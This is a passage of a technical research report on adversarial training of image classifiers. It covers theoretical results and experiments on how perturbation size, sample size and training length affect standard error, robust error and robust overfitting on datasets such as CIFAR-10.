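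Min and colleagues prove a similar result for misclassification error in their Manhattan model. Its inputs are points in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier's boundary can have a different height in each column, and ties go to the boundary closest to zero. If ε is below 2μ, adversarial training gives zero standard error at any n. If ε is above 2μ, training moves the boundary past the point of the opposite class in every column that appears in the training set. In the other columns, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both points correctly. With ten columns, the expected standard error is 5% after one sample, 33% after ten and almost 50% after fifty.

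An attack of size 2μ can move a point to the other class's position. In the Gaussian model, an attack larger than μ pushes the average example past the midpoint, where the other label is more likely. In both cases, training still uses the original label. But a strong regime can also occur with smaller attacks. In the two-valued example, an attack of size 0.2 is enough, even though it never hides which of the two values the feature had. The support vector machines got worse with more data at ε = 0.7, when the average example was still on its own side of the true boundary.

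### Few samples and attacks aimed at the signal

Robust error can also rise with the training radius even when no perturbation changes the correct label, as Clarysse and colleagues proved. In their setting, one coordinate of each input is ym, which determines the label, and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attack changes only the informative coordinate, by less than m, so a classifier that used that coordinate alone would have no robust error.

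Logistic regression trained to convergence finds the classifier with the largest margin, which means the greatest distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Attacking the training points moves them all towards the true boundary, reducing their signal from m to m − ε_train. The noise coordinates are untouched and still separate the training points, because a few random points in high dimension lie far apart. The trained weights are proportional to m − ε_train on the signal and to γ on the noise, where γ is the margin that the noise alone provides. At test radius ε_test, the robust error is

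$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(m-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(m-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}},$$

with Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It rises with ε_train whenever n is below d − 1.

Clarysse and colleagues' split of robust error into standard error and susceptibility (the chance that an attack flips the prediction, right or wrong) shows where the rise comes from. Take m = 3, σ = 1, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test radius of 2.5, the values they used in one simulation. With γ = 4.47, the formulas give:

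| Training radius | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 9% | 40% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 46% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

Training at the test radius makes predictions more stable, reducing susceptibility from 37% to 21%, but it does so by using the signal less, which raises standard error by 35 points. An attack that could also disturb the noise coordinates would penalize the weights on them, so this result doesn't apply to ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. The proof does extend to small ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes and do the most damage by changing a single coordinate.

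The same pattern appeared in images with attacks aimed at the object to be recognized. The Waterbirds data consist of land and water birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and the attacks brighten, darken or blur only the bird. With 20 training images, robust error rose with the training radius because standard error rose by more than susceptibility fell. Adversarial training against motion blur already helped with 50 images, but against the lighting attack it hurt up to about 200 images and helped beyond that. On subsets of CIFAR-10 attacked with a 2-by-2-pixel black square, adversarial training also raised robust error when data were scarce and lowered it when data were plentiful.

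Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised robust error when there were few training samples. A stronger search should have lowered that error if the failure came from a weak training attack, as in catastrophic overfitting.

### The best possible error rates under attack

The results so far concern particular models and training methods, so some other method might do better. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) derives limits that apply to every method of learning a classifier from n samples. It uses minimax rates, which describe how fast the best method's worst-case error over a class of data distributions can fall as n grows.

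Their adversarial excess risk is the robust error under an ℓ2 attack of radius r, minus the lowest standard error that any classifier could achieve. Ordinary excess risk is the same quantity at r = 0. They prove that adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of ordinary excess risk and the chance that an attack changes the prediction, and at least half that sum. Clarysse and colleagues call the second term susceptibility, so their split holds for any classifier up to a factor of two.

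The rates depend on two properties of the data. The smoothness β describes how gradually the probability of a label changes across the input space. The margin exponent α is larger when fewer inputs have a label probability near one half. If β is the same in all d dimensions and αβ < 1, the optimal adversarial excess risk is of order

$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}}+r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}} .$$

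More data shrinks only the first term. In the worst case, the second remains even when the data distribution is known exactly. The two terms are equal at a radius of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), which falls as n grows. In one dimension with β = 1 and α = 1/2, this radius is about 0.01 for a thousand samples and 0.0001 for a million, ignoring constant factors. Like ε*, it gives only the order of magnitude of r at which the transition occurs. Zhang and colleagues also use "phase transition" for the change from a fractional power of r to proportionality as αβ passes 1, which depends on the data and not on the attack.

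The second term comes from small regions where the more likely label differs from the one around them. A classifier can either keep the surrounding label and get the region's inputs wrong, or switch labels and leave a strip of vulnerable inputs along the region's edges. In one dimension, keeping the surrounding label across a region of width h adds about h^(β+1) to the robust error, while switching adds about r. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, minimizing robust error means not switching in regions narrower than about 0.1, but a classifier trained to minimize standard error should switch in many of them.

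Zhang and colleagues then limit a method's ordinary excess risk. They call this limit a budget and write it as ε, but this report writes it as b to avoid confusion with perturbation size. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, there are three regimes. The table gives the attack's contribution to adversarial excess risk in the one-dimensional example, again ignoring constants.

| Budget | Range of b | Attack's contribution | Value at r = 0.01 |
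|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | up to r^(3/2) | r^(1/2) | 0.100 |
| Moderate | from r^(3/2) to r^(3/4) | r·b^(−1/3) | 0.046 at b = 0.01 |
| Loose | above r^(3/4) | r^(3/4) | 0.032 |

In this example, achieving the optimal rate for standard error requires setting the budget b at about n^(−1/2). If r shrinks as n grows but stays much larger than n^(−2/3), that budget is too small to reach the loose regime, so no method can achieve the optimal rates for both standard and adversarial error across the whole class of distributions. At r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8) overall, but of order n^(−1/3) among methods with the optimal standard rate.

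That conflict can be very small. The two rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is less than 2 at a million samples. The conflict is larger at a fixed radius once the sample is big enough to make the budget tight. At r = 0.01, the factor is then about 3, which is the ratio of the first and last values in the table.

### Predictions for fully trained networks

In the weak regime, more data should eventually close the gap in standard error between adversarial and clean training. No one can use the models to confirm in advance that CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is in that regime, because a network's learned features have no known μ to compare with ε.

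In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks of several sizes. The gap in standard error shrank as the subsets grew, which matches the later stage of the weak regime. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate the gap, and the lower standard error that Gowal and colleagues got from extra images is consistent with this. But such a gap can close very slowly, as in the Gaussian example with ε just below μ, and it could also level off above zero.

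On MNIST, adversarial training lowered standard error, most of all with few samples. This can't happen in the Gaussian and two-valued models, where the gap is never negative. Raghunathan and colleagues give a different explanation, based on how complicated a robust function has to be. In their example, the true function is a staircase, and nearly all inputs fall on the middle of a step. Clean training on 40 samples fits a nearly straight line through these points, which predicts well. Adversarial training has to fit a function that is flat around every training point, so it produces a staircase with steps missing where there are no samples. With 25,000 samples, it recovers all the steps and has lower test error than clean training. When the true function is flat, the robust solution is simple and adversarial training helps at every sample size.

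*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) extends this account to linear regression with more parameters than samples. Adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can raise the standard error of the minimum-norm interpolator, because the smallest weights that fit the extra points may be a poor match for the input distribution.

The kind of data added matters as well as the amount. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then either continued with the full set or dropped the examples that were hardest to learn. Dropping them improved robust accuracy after adversarial training more than it improved standard accuracy after clean training. They also prove, for a simple logistic model, that a larger ε increases the difference in gradient size between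 hard and easy examples. So a larger training set can lower robust accuracy on real images if the added examples are hard enough.

None of the theorems in this section describes error partway through training. Chen, Min and their colleagues use exact minimizers of the training loss, Clarysse and colleagues use the classifier that training approaches after infinitely many steps, and the minimax rates don't involve training. Sample size also stays fixed during a run, because each epoch reuses the same images. We therefore can't use a rise in error with n to predict when, or whether, error rises during training.

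Clarysse and colleagues checked whether stopping early would remove the harm they found. With 20 Waterbirds images and the lighting attack, they stopped both adversarial and clean training at the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out data. Adversarial training still had a robust error of 33.5%, against 29.1% for clean training. Early stopping narrowed the difference, so late training accounted for only part of the harm.

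## When fitting every perturbed training example does no harm

A model with far more parameters than training examples can fit every label, including wrong ones, and still do almost as well on new data as the best possible model. Researchers call this benign overfitting. They first studied it in clean training, where the model only has to output the recorded label at each training point. Benign overfitting is harder to achieve in adversarial training, because the model has to output that label throughout a ball of radius ε around the point. A single mislabelled example therefore creates a region of wrong answers. An attacker can move a test input into that region from up to ε outside it, so every input within 2ε of a mislabelled training point is vulnerable.

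The harm depends on how many test inputs lie that close to a training point, and in high dimensions there may be almost none. A linear classifier shows how a model can then fit a wrong label with little effect on other inputs. Suppose each input contains 10,000 coordinates of independent standard Gaussian noise. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is about 10,000, while the dot product of two different noise vectors is typically about 100 in size. To raise the score of one mislabelled example by 1, training can add 1/10,000 of its noise vector to the weights. This changes a new input's score by about 0.01. The added weights have length 0.01, so they let an ℓ2 attack of size ε change the score by at most an extra 0.01ε. With four noise coordinates, the same correction would change a new input's score by about 0.5.

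### From linear classifiers to two-layer networks

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarial training can fit every perturbed training example without harm. Each input is yμ plus noise in d dimensions, so the class centres are at μ and −μ, and up to a fraction η of the labels are wrong. The proof assumes that d is at least of order n², where n is the number of training samples, and that ε is below both a constant and the largest margin that a linear classifier can achieve on the training set, wrong labels included.

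Under these conditions, the standard and robust errors are both at most η plus an extra term. For ℓ2 attacks, the extra term vanishes as d grows if ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than d^(1/2). An error of η is close to the best possible, since that share of the test labels may be wrong too. For attacks in norms such as ℓ∞, ε may also have to shrink as d grows.

In simulations with 50 training points and 10% label noise, training error reached zero in every setting. As d increased, both test errors fell steadily towards 10% when ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but fell and then rose when ‖μ‖ was d^0.2.

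Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, question whether the linear result is about overfitting, because it does not show that robust training error becomes small. The convergence lemma of Chen, Cao and Gu seems to resolve this in principle, because the weights approach the direction with the largest margin under attack, and that margin is positive when ε is below the limit. However, the guaranteed rate is extremely slow. With n samples, the lemma guarantees only that after t steps the cosine of the angle between the weights and that direction differs from 1 by at most a constant times log n/log t. If the constant is 1, guaranteeing a cosine of 0.99 with 50 samples takes about 10^170 steps.

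Wang and colleagues prove a stronger result for two-layer networks on similar data. Robust training error is zero from the first step onwards, and robust training loss can become as small as desired. This part of the theorem allows ε up to ‖μ‖, as long as the first step uses unperturbed inputs. Their bound on robust test error has a stricter condition,

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{C}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}},$$

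for some constant C. Quadrupling the dimension therefore halves the largest ε the bound allows. Well below this limit, robust test error is close to the label noise rate if the signal is strong enough. In their simulations, with ε at 5%, 10% or 15% of ‖μ‖, robust training loss went to zero while robust test error settled near the noise rate of 10%.

At ε = ‖μ‖, an attacker can move both class centres to the midpoint between them, and Wang and colleagues prove that every classifier then has a robust error of at least 50%. The error can rise gradually to this point rather than jump. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, ‖μ‖ = 5 and 10% of labels flipped, a classifier that uses the true direction has a robust error of 10% at ε = 1, 12% at 3, 24% at 4 and 55% at 5. Wang and colleagues do not establish what adversarial training does when ε is between the limit in their theorem and ‖μ‖.

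### Three regimes in a simplified vision transformer

A transformer can learn which parts of an image to use, and a perturbation can disrupt both that learning and the final classification. In their analysis of vision transformers, Zhang and colleagues find different behaviour at small, moderate and large perturbation sizes.

Their artificial images consist of M patches, each a vector with d coordinates. One patch is the signal, which is μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. These vectors have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles. The remaining patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to both signals, with standard deviation σ per coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a noise patch:

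$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

No labels are flipped, so some classifier can label all unperturbed data correctly. Overfitting here means memorizing noise patches, which is a weaker test of benign overfitting than fitting wrong labels.

The model's attention layer gives each patch a weight, and its value matrix determines how each patch affects the output. The attacker can change each patch by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. In the table, d_h is the width of the attention layer's query and key matrices, and κ is the target training loss.

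| Perturbations | Range of ε | Condition on the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to order ‖μ‖/log d_h | n·SNR² at least of constant order | Attention learns to favour the signal patch |
| Moderate | above that order, up to order ‖μ‖ | n·SNR² at least of order 1/κ | Attention stays nearly uniform and the model becomes linear |
| Large | ‖μ‖ or more | none | Every classifier has at least 25% robust error |

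In clean training, as attention shifts to the signal patch, the value matrix aligns more closely with the signal, which pushes attention more strongly towards that patch. Small perturbations hardly change the attention weights, so this feedback continues. This regime resembles training below ε*, although the boundary here comes from the attention layer. Moderate perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise patches, so every patch keeps an attention weight of about 1/M. The model can still fit the data and generalize, but it needs a stronger signal or more samples and takes about M times as many training steps.

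For small and moderate perturbations, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{robust test error}\le\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big).$$

Since d·SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ², the exponent is C(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ², where ‖μ‖ − ε is the signal length left after an attack. If C·d·SNR² = 20, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 0, 0.007 at half of ‖μ‖ and 0.82 at 0.9 of ‖μ‖. The increase from 0.007 to 0.82 shows that the guarantee weakens, but the actual error may not rise sharply, because a bound of 0.82 allows almost any error rate.

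The geometry of the data gives firmer evidence of a threshold, and places it below ε = ‖μ‖. Because the signals are orthogonal, they are 1.41‖μ‖ apart. Once ε reaches about 0.71‖μ‖, an attacker can move either signal to the midpoint and make the classes identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. But the formula above gives 0.18 at that radius when C·d·SNR² = 20. The moderate regime must therefore end before 0.71‖μ‖. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives the regime's upper limit only up to a constant factor.

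### What the transformer experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested the regimes on 25 artificial two-patch images with ε at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 of ‖μ‖. At 0.02, attention concentrated on the signal patch and the adversarial training loss went to zero. At 0.1, the loss also went to zero, but more slowly, and attention stayed nearly uniform. With d_h = 512, ‖μ‖/log d_h is about 0.16‖μ‖, so the change to uniform attention occurred somewhat below the order given by the theorem, which does not specify constants.

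At 0.5 the loss did not fall. Uniform attention explains this better than the paper's theorem on large perturbations, which the paper connects with the result but which applies only when ε ≥ ‖μ‖. A model that weights both patches equally gets signal from only one of them, while the attacker can alter both. This halves the largest ε the model can withstand, from 0.71‖μ‖ to about 0.35‖μ‖. The experiment measured attention, training loss and the size of the value matrix, but not test error, so it supports the account of training but provides little evidence about how generalization changes with ε.

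The experiments that measured test accuracy used a fixed ratio of ε to ‖μ‖. With the ratio at 0.05, the number of artificial training images, n, ranged from 2 to 22, and SNR ranged from 0.16 to 16. A clear boundary separated high from low accuracy, roughly where n·SNR² is constant. This is a phase transition in sample size and signal strength rather than in ε.

The same pattern appeared in a pretrained vision transformer with only its last attention layer trained, and on noisy versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For those three datasets, Zhang and colleagues scaled each image to an ℓ2 norm of 5 and treated the whole image as signal. Only part of a photograph identifies its class, so a ratio of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with 0.01 in the theorem.

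### When fitting wrong labels must do harm

More data can make harmless overfitting harmful. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) consider any classifier that fits a training set in which each label is wrong with probability η. They prove that if the set is large enough, an attacker can cause errors on at least a quarter of all inputs, however the classifier was trained. The classifier only has to fit the training points, not the balls around them.

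The proof covers the space of possible inputs with N balls of radius ε/2. With enough samples, all of the balls that hold most of the data contain a mislabelled training point. Any input in such a ball is within ε of that point, so the attacker can move the input there and get the wrong answer. The theorem requires

$$n\ge\frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

samples for the result to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If 100 balls cover the data, 10% of labels are wrong and δ = 0.05, about 66,000 samples are enough.

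For images, N can be enormous. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that covering the whole space of MNIST-sized images at ε = 0.2 would take about 10^784 samples. Real digits occupy only a small part of that space, but the exponential dependence on dimension cannot be removed for all data. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Paleka and Sanyal construct classifiers that fit 1.01^d noisy samples, yet have adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows.

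In experiments, wrong labels increase vulnerability with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to the kinds of function that networks and their training algorithms tend to produce. They also found that mistakes by human labellers did less damage than random label flips at the same rate.

### Noise that inflates the weights

Fitting noise can be harmful in regression even when the training points are far apart compared with ε. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) gives conditions under which a minimum-norm interpolator fitted to noisy labels has a standard risk that tends to zero as n grows but an adversarial risk that grows without bound, even though the true function is robust.

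Suppose 1,000 labels are pure noise with variance 1, and each input has a million independent Gaussian features with variance 10⁻⁶. A typical input has length 1, and the right prediction is always zero. The smallest weights that fit the labels have a squared length of about 1,000. On new unperturbed inputs, the mean squared error against the right prediction is only 0.001, because the noise is spread over many weak features. But an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 can raise the error to about 10 by aligning with the weight vector.

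If the features have variance 1, as in Chen, Cao and Gu's simulations, the same attack raises the error only from 0.0010 to about 0.0012. The inputs are then 1,000 times longer, so much smaller weights can fit the noise. The positive results rely on noise that is large compared with ε, while Hao and Zhang allow many features that are each weak enough for a fixed ε to overwhelm.

Hao and Zhang fit their models to clean inputs, so their result does not directly show that adversarial training is harmful. In the example with weak features, the formulas of Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training fits the data exactly only up to ε ≈ 0.01 and sets every weight to zero from about ε = 0.04. Training at ε = 0.1 would therefore not fit the noise. Hao and Zhang also prove that when labels contain signal as well as noise, under further conditions, no ridge penalty both keeps adversarial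 risk bounded and lets standard risk fall as fast as it does without a penalty.

They trace the harm to label noise. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs. They also extend the main result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network is approximately linear in them.

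### Good and bad fits to the same training set

A flexible network can fit a small region around each training point without disturbing its predictions elsewhere. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, use this to construct infinitely many networks with zero adversarial training loss and low robust test error. Each has approximately the form

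$$f(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\Gamma_i(x)+g(x)\Big(1-\sum_i\Gamma_i(x)\Big),$$

where g approximates the true function and Γ_i is a bump equal to 1 within ε of training point x_i and zero slightly further away. The network outputs the recorded label inside each ball and follows g elsewhere.

The construction requires the classes to be at least 2ε apart. It also requires any two training inputs, whatever their classes, to be more than 6ε apart in ℓ∞ distance, which is 48/255, or about 0.19, at ε = 8/255. Shi and colleagues cite a minimum distance of about 0.21 between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, but two images in the same class could be closer.

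The same formula also produces networks that generalize poorly. Replacing g with −g gives a network that still fits every perturbed training example but reverses the predictions almost everywhere else. Shi and colleagues do not state this as a theorem, but it follows from their construction. Robust test error therefore depends on which network training finds, even among networks with zero robust training loss. In Li and Li's analysis of patch data, for example, training finds a network that memorizes noise.

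For the good networks, fitting the training set adds robust error of at most order n(4ε)^d. With the size and dimension of CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, that is below 10^−2,700. The bound is this small mainly because it assumes that images are spread through the whole input space with a density comparable to a uniform one. Photographs are far more concentrated, so more test images could lie near training images than the formula implies.

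More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach the same problem through the law of robustness, which says that fitting noisy data with a smooth function takes many parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which a model's output can change with its input. For squared loss with label noise of variance σ², they prove that

$$\text{robust generalization gap}\ge\sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2 .$$

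With σ² = 0.25, zero clean training loss, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. At L = 5 the bound is zero, which is uninformative. Overfitting can be benign even when the gap is large, because no model can have an expected test loss below σ² on noisy labels. A model that fits those labels smoothly has a training loss far below σ², so it has a gap even if its test loss is the best possible.

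More and colleagues also show that, without further restrictions, fitting below the noise level requires L to be at least of order n^(1/d), whatever the perturbation size. This requirement is very weak for 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, where n^(1/d) is about 1.004. Their bound on L depends on ε only for functions with small robust loss.

### Why neither side settles the case of CIFAR-10

The guarantees for linear classifiers, two-layer networks and the simplified transformer all require d to be at least of order n². CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition, because it has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, which makes n² about 800,000 times larger than d. It also has far too few samples to cover the full space of CIFAR-10 images in the way Paleka and Sanyal do for MNIST, since that would take even more samples than their figure of 10^784. A much smaller cover may exist for natural photographs, but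 nobody knows its size.

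## How overfitting during training depends on perturbation size

Rice and colleagues demonstrated robust overfitting, a rise in robust test error late in training, by repeating Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Robust test error was 43.2% just after the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

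They found the same late rise on four datasets and in two norms. The final errors below are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
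| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The paper gives three different radii for the ImageNet ℓ2 run: 76/255, 128/255 and 3. A radius of 3 is the most plausible because the attack took seven steps of length 0.5.

The ImageNet rows are also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training models that another group had released, and the final ℓ∞ error varied by almost nine points from epoch to epoch. The ℓ∞ model's standard error rose too, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model got worse at classifying images in general. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, standard error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, and only robustness got worse.

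The lowest errors are biased downward because Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its test error, but the bias seems small. When they instead picked it using 1,000 held-out training images, an 18-layer network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

A weak test attack does not explain the rise either. In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured a rise of 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and 7.5 points under the stronger AutoAttack.

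This finding changed how researchers compare training methods. The published robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, which looked like a clear improvement on plain adversarial training, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. When both methods were stopped early, plain adversarial training did about as well as TRADES.

### Learning rates and network width

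Because the rise began so soon after the learning rate dropped, Rice and colleagues tried four schedules without large sudden drops. One lowered the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly, one followed a cosine curve, and one raised the rate before lowering it. Networks overfitted under all four, and none reached as low a robust error as the original schedule's best checkpoint.

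On SVHN, overfitting began before the first learning rate drop, as early as the ninth epoch for ℓ2 attacks. The learning rate started at 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reaches only after epoch 100. Rice and colleagues suggest that overfitting starts once the learning rate is below some level. If so, when overfitting starts would depend on the schedule as well as on ε, and a fair comparison between perturbation sizes would have to use the same schedule for each.

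A short enough run can end before overfitting begins. A network trained for 50 epochs with single-step attacks and a rising and falling learning rate had a final robust error of 53.2%, about the same as that of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run. With more epochs, the same schedule led to overfitting.

Model size has a different effect from training time, even though increasing either makes it easier to fit the training set. As Rice and colleagues widened the network at ε = 8/255, final robust test error followed a double-descent curve. The lowest robust test error reached during training also fell with width. But at every width, the final network was clearly less robust than the best checkpoint. Double descent in model size therefore doesn't explain robust overfitting, since making the network larger improves robustness but doesn't stop robust test error from rising late in training.

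Standard remedies for overfitting helped less than early stopping did. Cutout, which masks part of each training image, gave a final robust error of 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 49.1%. Early stopping gave 46.9% with the same 18-layer architecture.

### Overfitting at small and large perturbation sizes

The most useful comparison across values of ε is in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Wei, Guo and Wang trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at several ℓ∞ radii, with the same learning-rate schedule each time. Their training curves show only mild overfitting at 2/255 and progressively more up to 8/255. For radii from 8/255 upwards, they also give numbers, converted here from accuracy to error:

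| ε | Robust error at epoch 10 | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 63.1% | 52.2% | 57.5% | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 70.2% | 61.3% | 65.9% | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 76.2% | 68.7% | 71.9% | 3.2 |

The rise is therefore largest at 8/255 and smaller on either side. Wei and colleagues cite two earlier papers that also found less overfitting above 8/255. Their explanation is that at moderate ε, networks learn features shared by several classes and later stop using them, while at large ε they barely learn these features.

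The decline above 8/255 is less convincing than the increase below it. The evaluation radius apparently grew with the training radius, since the errors are close to those in the *SORA* sweep, where the two radii were equal. A network trained at 16/255 therefore had much less robust accuracy to lose, classifying 31.3% of the attacked test images correctly at its best checkpoint, compared with 47.8% at 8/255. The loss as a share of each network's best robust accuracy was nearly constant, at 11% for 8/255, 12% for 12/255 and 10% for 16/255.

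Overfitting is mild at 2/255 even though accuracy has more room to fall there than at the other radii. A network trained at 2/255 classifies about 80% of attacked test images correctly, the highest accuracy of the networks compared.

Other evidence also indicates that weak attacks cause little or no robust overfitting. An appendix to *Soften to Defend* reports that with small perturbations, test accuracy rose overall and did not decline late in training, whereas large perturbations led to overfitting. The text doesn't give the radii. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) describes the same contrast between weak and strong adversaries across various datasets, architectures and kinds of attack.

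The ℓ2 rows of Rice and colleagues' table fit this pattern loosely. An ℓ2 attack of size 128/255 is generally weaker than an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, and the rise in robust error was smaller for ℓ2 on all three datasets where they used both. In *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021), Li, Wu and colleagues found nearly the same rises as Rice and colleagues with an 18-layer network: 8.2 points for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 7.4 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100.

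Comparing rises at different radii across papers would be unwise, because reported rises on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from 5.3 to 9.3 points for 18-layer networks alone. That spread is larger than the difference between the rises at 8/255 and 16/255 in Wei and colleagues' table.

### Does ε* predict overfitting?

Xing and colleagues suggested that networks overfit harmfully only when ε is well above ε*, the perturbation size at which adversarial training begins to differ from clean training. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, for which ε* is about 0.5/255. At each epoch they measured the gap between adversarial test loss and adversarial training loss, then divided it by the gap at epoch 101. This ratio stayed small through the rest of training for ε up to 1/255 and grew more for larger ε.

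This is the right direction for ε* to be a useful predictor, but the experiment measures the gap between training and test loss, not robust overfitting. The gap can widen even while test loss improves. For example, if training loss falls from 0.34 to 0.10 and test loss falls from 0.52 to 0.50, the gap grows from 0.18 to 0.40. Test loss can also rise when test error doesn't, because the network can become more confident in answers that were already wrong.

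Dividing by the gap at epoch 101 also hides part of the effect of ε. The losses that Xing and colleagues report for each network's best epoch (101 to 104) give a gap that was already 0.11 for clean training, 0.16 at ε = 1/255 and 0.18 at ε = 2/255. The same ratio therefore means a larger absolute increase when ε is larger.

Their values of ε* also allow a test of whether overfitting depends on how far ε is above ε*. If it did, datasets with a higher ratio of ε to ε* should overfit more. The next table combines their values with the rises in robust test error from Rice and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the rise comes instead from Li and colleagues, because they used the same 18-layer architecture.

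| Dataset and norm | ε* | Training radius | Training radius divided by ε* | Rise in robust error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.5/255 | 8/255 | 16 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 1.0/255 | 8/255 | 8 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 24.8/255 | 128/255 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 4.9/255 | 8/255 | 1.6 | 6.6 |

The ratio of ε to ε* is a poor guide to how severe robust overfitting is. SVHN overfits about as much as CIFAR-100, although ε is barely above ε* for SVHN and eight times ε* for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 overfits only mildly, even though ε is four times ε*. Increasing ε from 8/255 to 16/255 doubles the ratio, but the rise in robust error gets smaller. These numbers are still consistent with the possibility that robust overfitting occurs only when ε is above ε*.

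Varying the training-set size is a sharper test, because ε* falls as the training set grows. If a higher ratio of ε to ε* meant more overfitting, adding data at a fixed ε should make overfitting worse. No published study seems to measure robust overfitting across a range of training-set sizes. The closest is an experiment by Rice and colleagues, who added 500,000 images, labeled by an ordinary classifier, to CIFAR-10 and trained at ε = 8/255.

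Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting. Robust test error fluctuated widely over the last five epochs, averaging 47.1% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. That average is well above the best checkpoint's 40.2%, but they attribute most of the difference to the fluctuation rather than a steady rise. This result is the opposite of what we would expect from ε*. It isn't a clean test of sample size, though, because the extra images came from another source and some of their labels were probably wrong.

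### Does overfitting peak where the network stops fitting?

Another possibility is that overfitting is worst near the robust interpolation threshold, the perturbation size above which a network can no longer fit its perturbed training set. Late training could do the most harm there, because a network has little left to memorize if it has already fitted almost everything by the time the learning rate drops, and it can't memorize perturbed images that it can't fit at all.

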